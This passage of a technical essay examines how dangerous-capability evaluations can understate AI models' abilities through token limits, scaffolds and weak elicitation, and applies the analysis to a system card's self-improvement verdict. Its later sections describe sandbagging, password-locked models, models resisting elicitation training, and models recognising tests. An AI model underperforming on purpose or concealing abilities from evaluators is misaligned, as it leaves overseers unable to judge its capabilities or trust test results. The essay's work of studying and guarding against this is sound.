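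On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. If the invented test used similar tasks and stopped at 10 million tokens, it would miss a gain of roughly 8 points. That alone would not overturn the verdict, but it would leave room for only 3 or 4 points from all other sources. The estimate is rough because the 8% counts tasks that a model solved at least once, not the change in average success rate.

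AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used longer tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. This figure must be relative too, because a gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 extra steps on average, which is hard to reconcile with a best single run of 22 steps. The strongest model averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so if the 59% applied to that model, it gained about 6 steps, or 18 percentage points.

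The gap also depends on what counts as success. According to AISI, no model finished the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Testers who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 10 million tokens would have scored that model zero, and the elicitation gap would have been about 60 percentage points.

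If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the measured gain is a minimum. A gain above the tipping point is enough to reject a below-threshold verdict, but a smaller one does not confirm the verdict, because a larger budget might raise it past the tipping point.

### What a plateau rules out

HealthBench is the only benchmark on which every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, but a model giving medical advice can check little of its work.

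A flat curve shows that longer runs don't help, but other ways of using the same budget still might. McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget into ten short, independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On HealthBench, with scores converted to pass or fail, this raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. An attacker would need to recognise the best of the ten answers, which is easy for someone who can test an exploit against a copy of the target but much harder for someone following laboratory instructions.

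A plateau may also disappear with the next model. In 2024, METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. Newer models on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving with a budget 100 times larger.

### A worked example with time horizons

AISI also measures ability as a time horizon, but at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the most capable models, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

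Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 8 hours, which is an invented figure, and reports "below" because a test with 2.5 million tokens gave a horizon of 2 hours. Time horizons tend to grow by multiplication, so it is natural to express the tipping point as a ratio:

tipping factor = threshold ÷ measured horizon = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

The larger budget multiplies the horizon by about 7, which is more than enough to overturn the finding. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a factor of 4 is about 9 months of progress, and the smaller budget understated the horizon by about 13 months of progress.

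The same change in budget would not overturn every "below" verdict. AISI describes another recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of 6. Its tipping factor against the 8-hour threshold is 12, so a "below" verdict would still hold.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. However, the verdict depends only on whether the horizon is above 8 hours, and the tasks cover that length. The 2-hour estimate is also uncertain, because two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of the six longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so AISI gives their horizons very high upper limits. A decision rule based on the upper limit would have a tipping factor smaller than 4 and might not have allowed a "below" verdict at all.

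AISI had good reason to set a low limit, because it wanted results that were comparable over time, and without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. But a limit chosen for tracking trends is the wrong one for deciding whether a model is below a capability threshold.

### Converting a gap into tokens

To express the tipping gap in tokens, testers need to know how quickly the score rises with the budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points on its hacking tasks. If so:

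points per doubling = gain ÷ log₂(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

budget multiple needed = 2^(gap ÷ points per doubling)

AISI's hypothetical rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, producing the 18-point gap in the invented example would take 3.3 doublings, or about 10 times the token budget. The 11.6-point gap would take 2.2 doublings, or about 4.5 times the budget. If the invented test had a limit of 2 million tokens, the verdict would no longer hold at about 9 million, and the best estimate would reach the threshold at about 20 million.

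In March 2026, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers could repeat all 100 invented tasks at that limit for around $1,000, so they have little reason to estimate the effect instead of measuring it.

The budget needed depends heavily on the slope. The slope of 5.4 points per doubling comes from an illustration, and all the slopes in the table above are lower. At FrontierMath's 3.5 points per doubling, an 11.6-point gain would take 10 times the budget. At Humanity's Last Exam's 1.9 points, it would take about 70 times the budget, and on HealthBench no realistic budget would be enough.

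Some slopes are much steeper. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write training tasks for other models. Its default time limit was 45 minutes, and the researchers could not tell whether low-scoring agents lacked ability or time. They reran one model, Kimi K3, with 180 minutes, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. That is about 18 points per doubling of the time limit. At that rate, a gain of 11.6 points would take only 1.6 times the budget. The extra time let the agent test its draft tasks on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone.

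The constant slope is itself an assumption, and it can fail in several ways:

- *The curve may flatten.* MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from a research nonprofit, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examines. A constant slope would then make the verdict look more fragile than it is.
- *The curve may steepen.* METR (2026) points out that some returns to spending follow a power law, in which each doubling multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. A power law fits AISI's two hypothetical points just as well. It implies that the 18-point gap needs 5.2 times the budget instead of 10, and the 11.6-point gap 2.4 times instead of 4.5.
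- *The curve may have steps.* AISI found that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to how long it takes a skilled human. An hour-long task costs millions of tokens and a week-long one billions. A score rises smoothly only if the test has tasks of every length. If all the failed tasks take about 20 hours, the score may not move until the budget reaches tens of millions of tokens, then jump.

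Testers cannot tell from two points which of these shapes is right, so they need scores at several budgets. METR adds that a model may plan differently if it knows its budget, as a person would with a week instead of a day. The early part of a long run may therefore not match a run with a short limit.

### Scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning

The gain from a better scaffold depends on which scaffold the testers started with. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The other two had the model plan first, and one of these added a separate role to review progress.

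The largest difference between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the difference was 6 points. The simple loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so scaffold structure may not explain the whole difference.

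A 28-point gain would easily overturn the invented verdict, but only if the testers had used the worst of the three scaffolds. Testers who had already used the best one would gain nothing from the others. METR's default scaffolds are an example of a good starting point. METR (2026) compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that neither tool gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon.

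Large gains do occur when the initial elicitation is weak. Starace cites *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. The same paper forecast that in January 2026 the difference between low and high effort would be 33 points on software tasks and 11 points on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The first difference is nearly three times the 11.6-point tipping gap, and the second is slightly below it.

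METR studied a longer sequence of improvements in 2024. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it measured separately the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. On 195 fairly easy agent tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after it. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

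METR's confidence interval is centred on 8 points and includes zero, so if it is symmetric, it also extends to at least 16. For a well-trained model, the result is therefore compatible with no further gain and with a gain larger than the 11.6 points needed to overturn the invented verdict.

METR lists reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. It chose the tasks partly to show differences between these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, both of which might exaggerate the gains. But it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and dangerous tasks may leave more room for improvement because OpenAI had not already trained the model on similar work.

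Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompts miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable. The target elicitation should therefore include fine-tuning if the attacker could do it. The experiments do not show how many points fine-tuning would add to an ordinary model, because the researchers chose how much ability to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to.

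### Applying a gain to a different model

AISI reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A gain measured on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's.

Results from older models probably understate how much newer models gain from larger token budgets, though not in every field. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with extra tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. On AISI's hacking tasks, the rank correlation between release date and this rate was 0.94, with newer models improving faster. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and there was almost no relationship on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

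The trend is the opposite for repeated attempts. Splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of three of them. Gains from scaffolds follow neither pattern. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

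As with overlapping faults, testers can't add up gains from different sources. A longer run and ten separate attempts may draw on the same tokens, so an attacker with a fixed budget can't get the full benefit of both. Other improvements only work together. A budget of 50 million tokens is of little use to a model that can't keep track of such a long run, so AISI combined its larger budgets with automatic summaries.

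Gains from combining changes in prompt wording seem easier to bound. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) broke prompts into small pieces that each improved a model's performance, then compared the effects of adding pieces separately and together. The combined gain was rarely larger than the sum of the separate gains. If that held for the invented test, five prompt changes worth 2 points each would add at most about 10 points, which is less than the tipping gap.

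Testing the same model on the same tasks avoids these problems. When testers have to borrow a gain from another study, a range of plausible gains reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. For example, a range of 3 to 8 points would not overturn the invented verdict, while a range of 6 to 18 points would leave it unresolved.

### Estimating what further search would find

Every measured gain comes from improvements that someone has already tried. Some statistical methods estimate what further effort of the same kind would add.

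Spangher and colleagues borrow one from ecology. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals repeatedly and counting how often they see the same ones again. If most catches are repeats, few animals remain unseen. The researchers treat useful pieces of prompt in the same way and estimate their total number with this formula:

estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ [2(f₂ + 1)]

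Here S is the number of different pieces found so far, f₁ the number found exactly once, and f₂ the number found exactly twice. Suppose a search finds 40 pieces, 12 of them once and 5 of them twice. The estimated total is 40 + 132/12 = 51, so about 11 useful pieces are still missing. A curve fitted to the value of the pieces found so far then estimates how much the missing ones would add.

Spangher and colleagues tested the method on their own past searches, and its median error was about 0.02 when predicting performance eight pieces ahead. However, the formula tends to underestimate how many pieces are missing, and a missing piece might be unusually powerful. The method also covers only what the same kind of search could find, so it leaves out changes such as the overall tone of a prompt and could not have predicted the large gain GPT-4 Turbo got from a new scaffold.

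Other methods predict success over many attempts from only a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the chance of success varies between tasks according to a flexible curve called a beta distribution. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each task, then calculate how many tasks the model would solve within, say, 1,000 attempts. Their predictions matched the results of real large-scale sampling better than those of earlier methods. The method assumes that attempts at a task are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

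Such a forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that a test with n attempts per task generally cannot determine the success rate for a larger number of attempts, k, however many tasks it includes. It can only give a range. If F is the share of tasks on which all n attempts fail, the share on which all k attempts would fail lies between F^(k/n) and F.

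The invented model failed 88% of its tasks in one attempt each. If the target elicitation allowed ten attempts, the model would solve between 12% and 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of the tasks, before allowing for sampling error. The lower figure applies if the model always solves the same 12 tasks and no others, and the higher one if every task has the same 12% chance of being solved on each attempt. Suppose the testers then ran each task five times and found that 75% of the tasks failed every time. The range for ten attempts would narrow to between 25% and 44%, which still includes the 30% threshold.

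Uncertainty can be very large when forecasting to many more attempts. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task to test how tightly results from 16 attempts constrain the failure rate at 1,000. In four case studies, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. They also compared the beta method's forecasts with estimates from the full data. In one case, the forecast failure rate was at least 85 times too low, which overstated the model's capability. In the other three, it was too high by at least 4.5% to 29%, which understated capability and is the more dangerous error for a below-threshold finding.

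Predicting the results of long runs from short ones is less developed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models wrong answers separately from answers cut off by a token limit, the distinction testers need for unresolved failures. But it fitted part of its model using budgets of 128 to 4,096 tokens, thousands of times smaller than AISI's. AISI is developing its own forecasting methods and trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Until such methods have been tested on long agent runs, a forecast from short runs only weakly supports a below-threshold verdict.

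## Testing the elicitation on models known to have the ability

The below-threshold verdict in the invented example holds only if the test draws out more than 61% of what the model could do. The gains other teams have measured give a rough idea of whether it does. Testers can get more direct evidence by running the same procedure on a *positive control*, a model they already know can solve the tasks, and counting how many it solves.

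Other fields use positive controls because a broken measurement and a missing effect look the same. *SteerCheck* (2026) checks methods for steering a language model by altering its internal activity. It reports its positive controls before its main results, on the grounds that nobody can interpret a failure on the audit until something has passed it.

### Estimating the sensitivity

Suppose an older model can solve a certain 20 tasks under the target elicitation. The testers rerun those tasks with the elicitation they used in the test, and the older model solves 17. The estimated sensitivity is 0.85. Since 20 tasks is a small sample, the testers should compare the lower confidence limit with the tipping sensitivity of 0.61. The Wilson formula gives a lower limit if the square-root term is subtracted instead of added:

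| Control result | Estimated sensitivity | Lower 95% limit | "Below" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Fails |
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Barely holds |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | Holds |
| 75 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Holds |

With the exact method, 16 successes in 20 control tasks give a lower limit of 0.60, which is below the tipping sensitivity of 0.62, so the verdict fails. Testers should therefore choose the method before they run the control. Even if the control succeeds on every task, the exact method requires at least seven tasks to support the verdict. If the control's true success rate is 75%, testers need about 70 tasks for an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.61.

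Comparing two 95% limits in this way is conservative. Dividing the model's upper limit of 18.4% by 0.68 gives a corrected upper limit of 27%, but the true rate would be that high only if chance had skewed both the main test and the control in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, testers can combine them on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The corrected limit is then about 23% for a control result of 17 of 20, and 27% for 15 of 20. A result of 15 of 20 therefore passes the combined calculation but fails the simple one, so testers also need to choose between the two calculations in advance.

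Evidence that the control model has the ability must come from outside the test. If the testers know about the ability only from running the same procedure earlier, the model will solve most of the tasks again, no matter what the procedure misses. Longer runs with better tools would be independent evidence, as would things people have done with the model since its release.

The control can also score well overall when the elicitation fails on one kind of task. If the three tasks the control failed were the only three that needed a web browser, the test could be missing nearly all of the new model's ability on such tasks. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on modelling emotion in sound, ran its controls on individuals as well as on the group average, because its conclusion was about individuals.

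That paper also describes a check that evaluators could copy. Cleaning the recordings made a known effect easier to detect but did not strengthen the effect the researchers were looking for. In a capability evaluation, a larger token budget might raise the control's score from 12 of 20 to 17 of 20 but leave the new model at 12 of 100. The testers would then know that the larger budget can help a model but did not help this one.

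### Weighing a result with no successes

Some tests have a yes-or-no result, such as whether a team of experts could get the model to complete an attack. Kaur shows how to weigh a negative result using two probabilities. Kaur defines them for harmful outputs, but they work equally well for abilities:

- q₁ is the chance that the procedure gives a positive result if the model has the ability.
- q₀ is the chance that it gives a positive result if the model does not.

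If n independent trials are all negative, the odds that the model has the ability change by this factor, known as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In one of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A single negative trial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Someone who began with even odds that the model has the ability should now put the chance at 10%.

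In another example, q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, perhaps because leaked answers let almost any model succeed. Five negative trials multiply the odds by (0.10/0.15)⁵, or 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one negative trial of the first procedure. If q₁ and q₀ were equal, a negative result would be no evidence. Testers therefore also need to run the procedure on a model that lacks the ability. If they can't estimate q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which understates the evidence.

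Trials have to be independent of each other. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by miscounting trials. With the first pair of probabilities, counting five attempts within one campaign as five trials would appear to cut the odds by a factor of 59,049 instead of 9.

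The number of campaigns needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less. Two negative campaigns of the first kind give a ratio of only 1/81, so the regulator would need three.

q₁ has to come from a positive control, and the uncertainty in it matters. Suppose the procedure succeeds in 9 of 10 independent campaigns against a model with the ability. The estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the exact lower limit is only 0.61. At that value, a negative campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.

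### When the control differs from the model under test

Kaur acknowledges assuming that the control can stand in for the new model. In the invented example, even a small error in this assumption matters. The lower limit of 0.68 is only about a tenth above the tipping sensitivity, so the verdict is no longer secure if the test draws out 10% less of the new model's ability than of the control's.

Elicitation that works on an older model, used as a control, may still fall short on the new one. Testers may have spent months adapting their scaffold to the older model. Newer models also tend to gain more from large token budgets on some kinds of task, so a tight limit could lower the new model's score more than the control's. And the tasks an older model can solve are usually easier. If the control's 20 tasks each take a skilled person an hour, success on them is little evidence that the budget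 is adequate for tasks that take ten hours.

Testers can reduce these problems by matching the control tasks to the main test in length and type, and by using several controls and relying on the lowest sensitivity among them. They can also create a control from the new model itself.

### Models trained to hide an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the researchers trained each password-locked model to imitate a much weaker one whenever the prompt lacked the password. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion.

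A password-locked model is a useful control because testers can use the password to measure the ability that elicitation should recover. Suppose a locked model solves 40% of tasks with the password and 12% without it, and elicitation without the password raises its score from 12% to 34%. The sensitivity of the elicitation, meaning the share of the password score that it reaches, is 34/40, or 0.85.

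On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the level the model reached with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. They note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning did poorly on mathematics when the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

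Recovering a locked ability shows that the fine-tuning method can reveal an ability the model has but does not display, but the experiment does not test whether the token budget or the tools were adequate. The researchers also warn that a naturally hidden ability might depend on context in more complicated ways than a password-locked one, and might surface too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

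Some models can also resist the training used to elicit their abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers built to resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on others, though monitoring could detect the simple forms of resistance they studied. High sensitivity on password-locked models is therefore good evidence that a model isn't failing to show an ability by accident, but much weaker evidence that it isn't trying to hide one.

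### Deliberate underperformance

Allowing for sampling error, if the invented model were hiding 39% of its ability, that would be enough to reverse the finding that it is below the capability threshold.

It is much harder to judge whether that is plausible. The gains other teams measured came from models that were presumably trying to succeed, so they show how much poor tools or tight budgets limit the ability such models display. A sandbagging model's shortfall depends on what the model is trying to achieve. If the model can guess the threshold, it can aim to score below it, so a finding that would take a 40-point gap to overturn would be hardly more reassuring than one that would take 11.6 points.

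Current models can underperform on purpose without being caught, at least when someone tells them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model could do this on capability tests when instructed to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, not that it is inclined to, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Still, a developer can't rule out sandbagging just because it looked for signs and found none.

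Outside testers have also had trouble identifying sandbagging models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team examined five models, two of which other researchers had trained to underperform. After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, the team had classified only one correctly. It had flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers, and the one model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it classified two of the five correctly.

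### Do models know they are being tested?

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them, and recent models often suspect that they are in one:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings.
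- Models don't always mention their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a think tank, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed 11%.

These percentages measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 openly available models and found at least three traits that were only weakly related. Apollo's figures also come from tests of how models behave, not of what they can do. Capability tests often look like exams anyway, so it matters more whether recognising the test changes the score.

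There is much less evidence on that. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. A below-threshold verdict depends on the direction and size of this effect, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published almost nothing about either.

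Awareness of being tested does not always lower a model's scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models underperform. On coding tasks, models stated an intention to do badly but still produced correct code. Awareness can also raise scores, since a model that knows it is being tested may use that knowledge to cheat, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

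A positive control is less informative if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test and the control model doesn't. Kaur notes that a q₁ measured on the control will then be too high. The sensitivity of 0.85 in the invented example could be too high for the same reason.

### A verdict that assumes no sandbagging

Developers can still publish a conditional verdict. For the invented model, they might write, "The model's success rate under the target elicitation is below 30%, provided that the model was not deliberately underperforming and that the test drew out more than 61% of its ability." The positive control supports the second condition, but the first needs separate evidence.

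Redwood Research describes two ways to provide it. One is to argue that sandbagging is unlikely, using three kinds of evidence:

- *The model can't work out how to sandbag.* This was plausible for older models, but the GPT-6 Astra results make it hard to argue for the most capable ones.
- *The score fits the trend from earlier models.* An unexpected drop would be suspicious. But many abilities improve unevenly, so a normal-looking score proves little.
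- *The pattern of successes looks normal.* Models usually do better on easier tasks. If the invented model had solved several ten-hour tasks but failed similar ten-minute ones, the testers would have reason to investigate.

The other way is to train the model on the kind of task being tested, which is likely to remove any sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends this for now. In every sandbagging model it studied, training on a single correct demonstration from the same evaluation restored full performance, while training on different tasks did not work. The paper studied only a few models, all password-locked, so full performance may be harder to restore in a model that is really sandbagging.

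The training tasks also have to cover any ability the model might be hiding. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the underperformance. In the invented example, the testers should therefore write demonstrations for every family of tasks. The demonstrations must also be good enough, which may be impossible if the model is better at the tasks than the people demonstrating them.

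Suppose the model's score rises from 12% to 25% after this training. The testers may not know whether they uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one, since honest models in the auditing game sometimes improved as well. If the target elicitation includes fine-tuning, this distinction doesn't matter, because the new upper limit is about 33% and the testers can no longer report "below" in either case. If the score stays near 12%, the model is unlikely to be hiding an ability of the kind that fine-tuning has recovered in experiments.

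Testers can also vary how much the tasks look like a test. If the score doesn't change, that is some evidence that the model's awareness of being tested isn't affecting it, although the model might have recognised every version as a test.

None of this evidence removes the condition completely. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no test based only on behaviour can distinguish a model that answers exactly like a weaker one from a model that really is weaker. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on such tests has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof does not establish whether a real model could keep up the imitation, so it does not show that sandbagging is likely. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the invented model was hiding a dangerous ability can be at most 90% confident that it is below the threshold, however many tasks the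 testers add.

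## Applying the analysis to a published report

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. In the remaining category, AI self-improvement (the ability to carry out or speed up AI research), OpenAI concluded that "Astra does not reach our High threshold."

OpenAI gives a score and a number of tasks for this verdict, but its text does not give the threshold. Without the threshold, the tipping point can't be calculated exactly, but the published numbers set an upper limit on it.

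### The test behind the verdict

OpenAI used five tests. In the most informative one, Astra had to find and fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. These bugs had originally taken experienced researchers hours to days. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs solved and 9 unsolved. OpenAI describes this score as below its "indicative threshold" for High.

The other four tests cover writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving existing models through further training, and solving 72 machine learning competition problems. OpenAI's text does not compare Astra's results on any of these with a threshold or explain how the five results combine into a rating, so the calculation can only test the debugging result.

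| What the calculation needs | What OpenAI's text gives |
|---|---|
| Successes and tasks | 78.05% of 41 bugs |
| Attempts per bug | Not stated |
| Threshold | No value |
| Decision rule | Not stated |
| Target elicitation | Not stated |
| Token budget, time limit and tools | Not stated for this test |
| Removal of refusals | Described for biology, not for this test |
| Fine-tuning to improve the score | None reported for this test |
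| Correlation between bugs | Not stated |
| Positive control | None reported for this test |

OpenAI reports trying several elicitation methods for its capability tests in general, including scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". It calls the results a lower bound and says that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability. OpenAI had introduced the debugging test in its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, and the text of that report gave no threshold either.

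### The tipping point for each possible threshold

The exact upper confidence limit for 32 successes in 41 tasks is 88.0%. The Wilson limit, which tends to be too low at high success rates, is 86.8%.

Astra scored 78.05%, which was below the threshold, so the threshold must be above 78.05% and at most 100%. Better elicitation would therefore have to raise the score by at most nine bugs, or 22 percentage points, to reach the threshold. The table gives the tipping point for five possible thresholds. It is shown in bugs because each bug is worth 2.4 points, and also as an odds ratio because a score this high has little room to rise.

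| Threshold, if it were | Extra bugs for the score to reach it | Odds ratio needed | Extra bugs for the upper limit to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1.13 | Already above |
| 85% | 3 | 1.59 | Already above |
| 90% | 5 | 2.53 | 2 |
| 95% | 7 | 5.34 | 4 |
| 100% | 9 | Infinite | 9 |

If the threshold is 85%, Astra's score is below it, but the test is too small to show with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is also below it. Testers who required the upper confidence limit to be under the threshold could not have reported "below" even with perfect elicitation. If the threshold is 90%, they could have reported "below", but two more solved bugs would have changed the result.

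Flaws in the tasks could also change the score. OpenAI stopped using an older self-improvement test partly because some of its tasks were impossible to solve under the test conditions. If three of the nine bugs Astra left unsolved were also impossible, it would have solved 32 of the remaining 38, or 84%. If five were impossible, the score would be 89%. OpenAI's researchers did fix the original bugs, but they may have had information or tools that the test did not provide.

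The tasks also vary in kind. Six require the model to find misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI does not say how many of these six Astra solved, so its score on the other 35 could be anywhere from 74% (26 solved, if it solved all six) to 91% (32 solved, if it solved none of the six).

### Whether better elicitation could add that many bugs

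For AI self-improvement, the target elicitation is the level OpenAI's own staff could achieve, since they are the people most likely to use the model for AI research. They can fine-tune the model and spend far more on computing than most attackers.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show how much effort that can mean. When Astra attacked a web browser, it had internet access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so elicitation may not fully explain the different results. But if the debugging test gave each bug a single agent and a short time limit, it used far less elicitation effort than OpenAI's researchers could.

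The gains that other teams have measured suggest what stronger elicitation might add:

| Change in elicitation | Measured gain | Equivalent on the debugging test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million to 30 million tokens, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 points | Less than one bug |
| Each doubling of the token budget, TerminalBench | 2.8 points | About one bug |
| Worst to best scaffold, GPT-5.5 on web research questions | 6 points | Two or three bugs |
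| Low to high effort, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software tasks | Odds ratio of 3.3 | About six bugs |

If the threshold is 80% or 85%, a fairly ordinary improvement in elicitation could be enough to overturn the finding. At 90%, the required gap is five bugs. Only the gain in the last row is that large, and it came from a weak starting point. At 95%, the required gap is seven bugs, more than any of the four gains. An outside reader would need to know the threshold and how thorough the original elicitation was to tell which case applies.

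One reason to expect smaller gains is that the nine unsolved bugs are probably harder than the 32 that Astra solved.

Sandbagging could hide more. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size on the debugging test would hide six or seven bugs, although Astra was following instructions when it underperformed.

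Stronger elicitation could also raise scores on two of the other self-improvement tests. OpenAI shortened the time limit on the test of further training from ten hours to five. On AutoDataBench, a similar task, quadrupling the time limit nearly tripled one model's score. For the competition problems, OpenAI produced a set of strong solutions with software that spends extra computing on each problem, then ranked solutions produced without that software against them. Running Astra with the software would directly measure part of the elicitation gap.

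The published figures therefore show only that Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on one test, under conditions that OpenAI does not describe. They do not show that it would stay below the threshold with the elicitation OpenAI's researchers could use. The calculation also does not show that a higher debugging score would have changed the rating, since OpenAI might have required high scores on other tests too.

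According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI launched the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with a High rating for self-improvement, while the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the High threshold. This does not make the September verdict wrong, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model, but a new version did cross the threshold within 11 weeks.

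### Critical biology: thresholds without success rates

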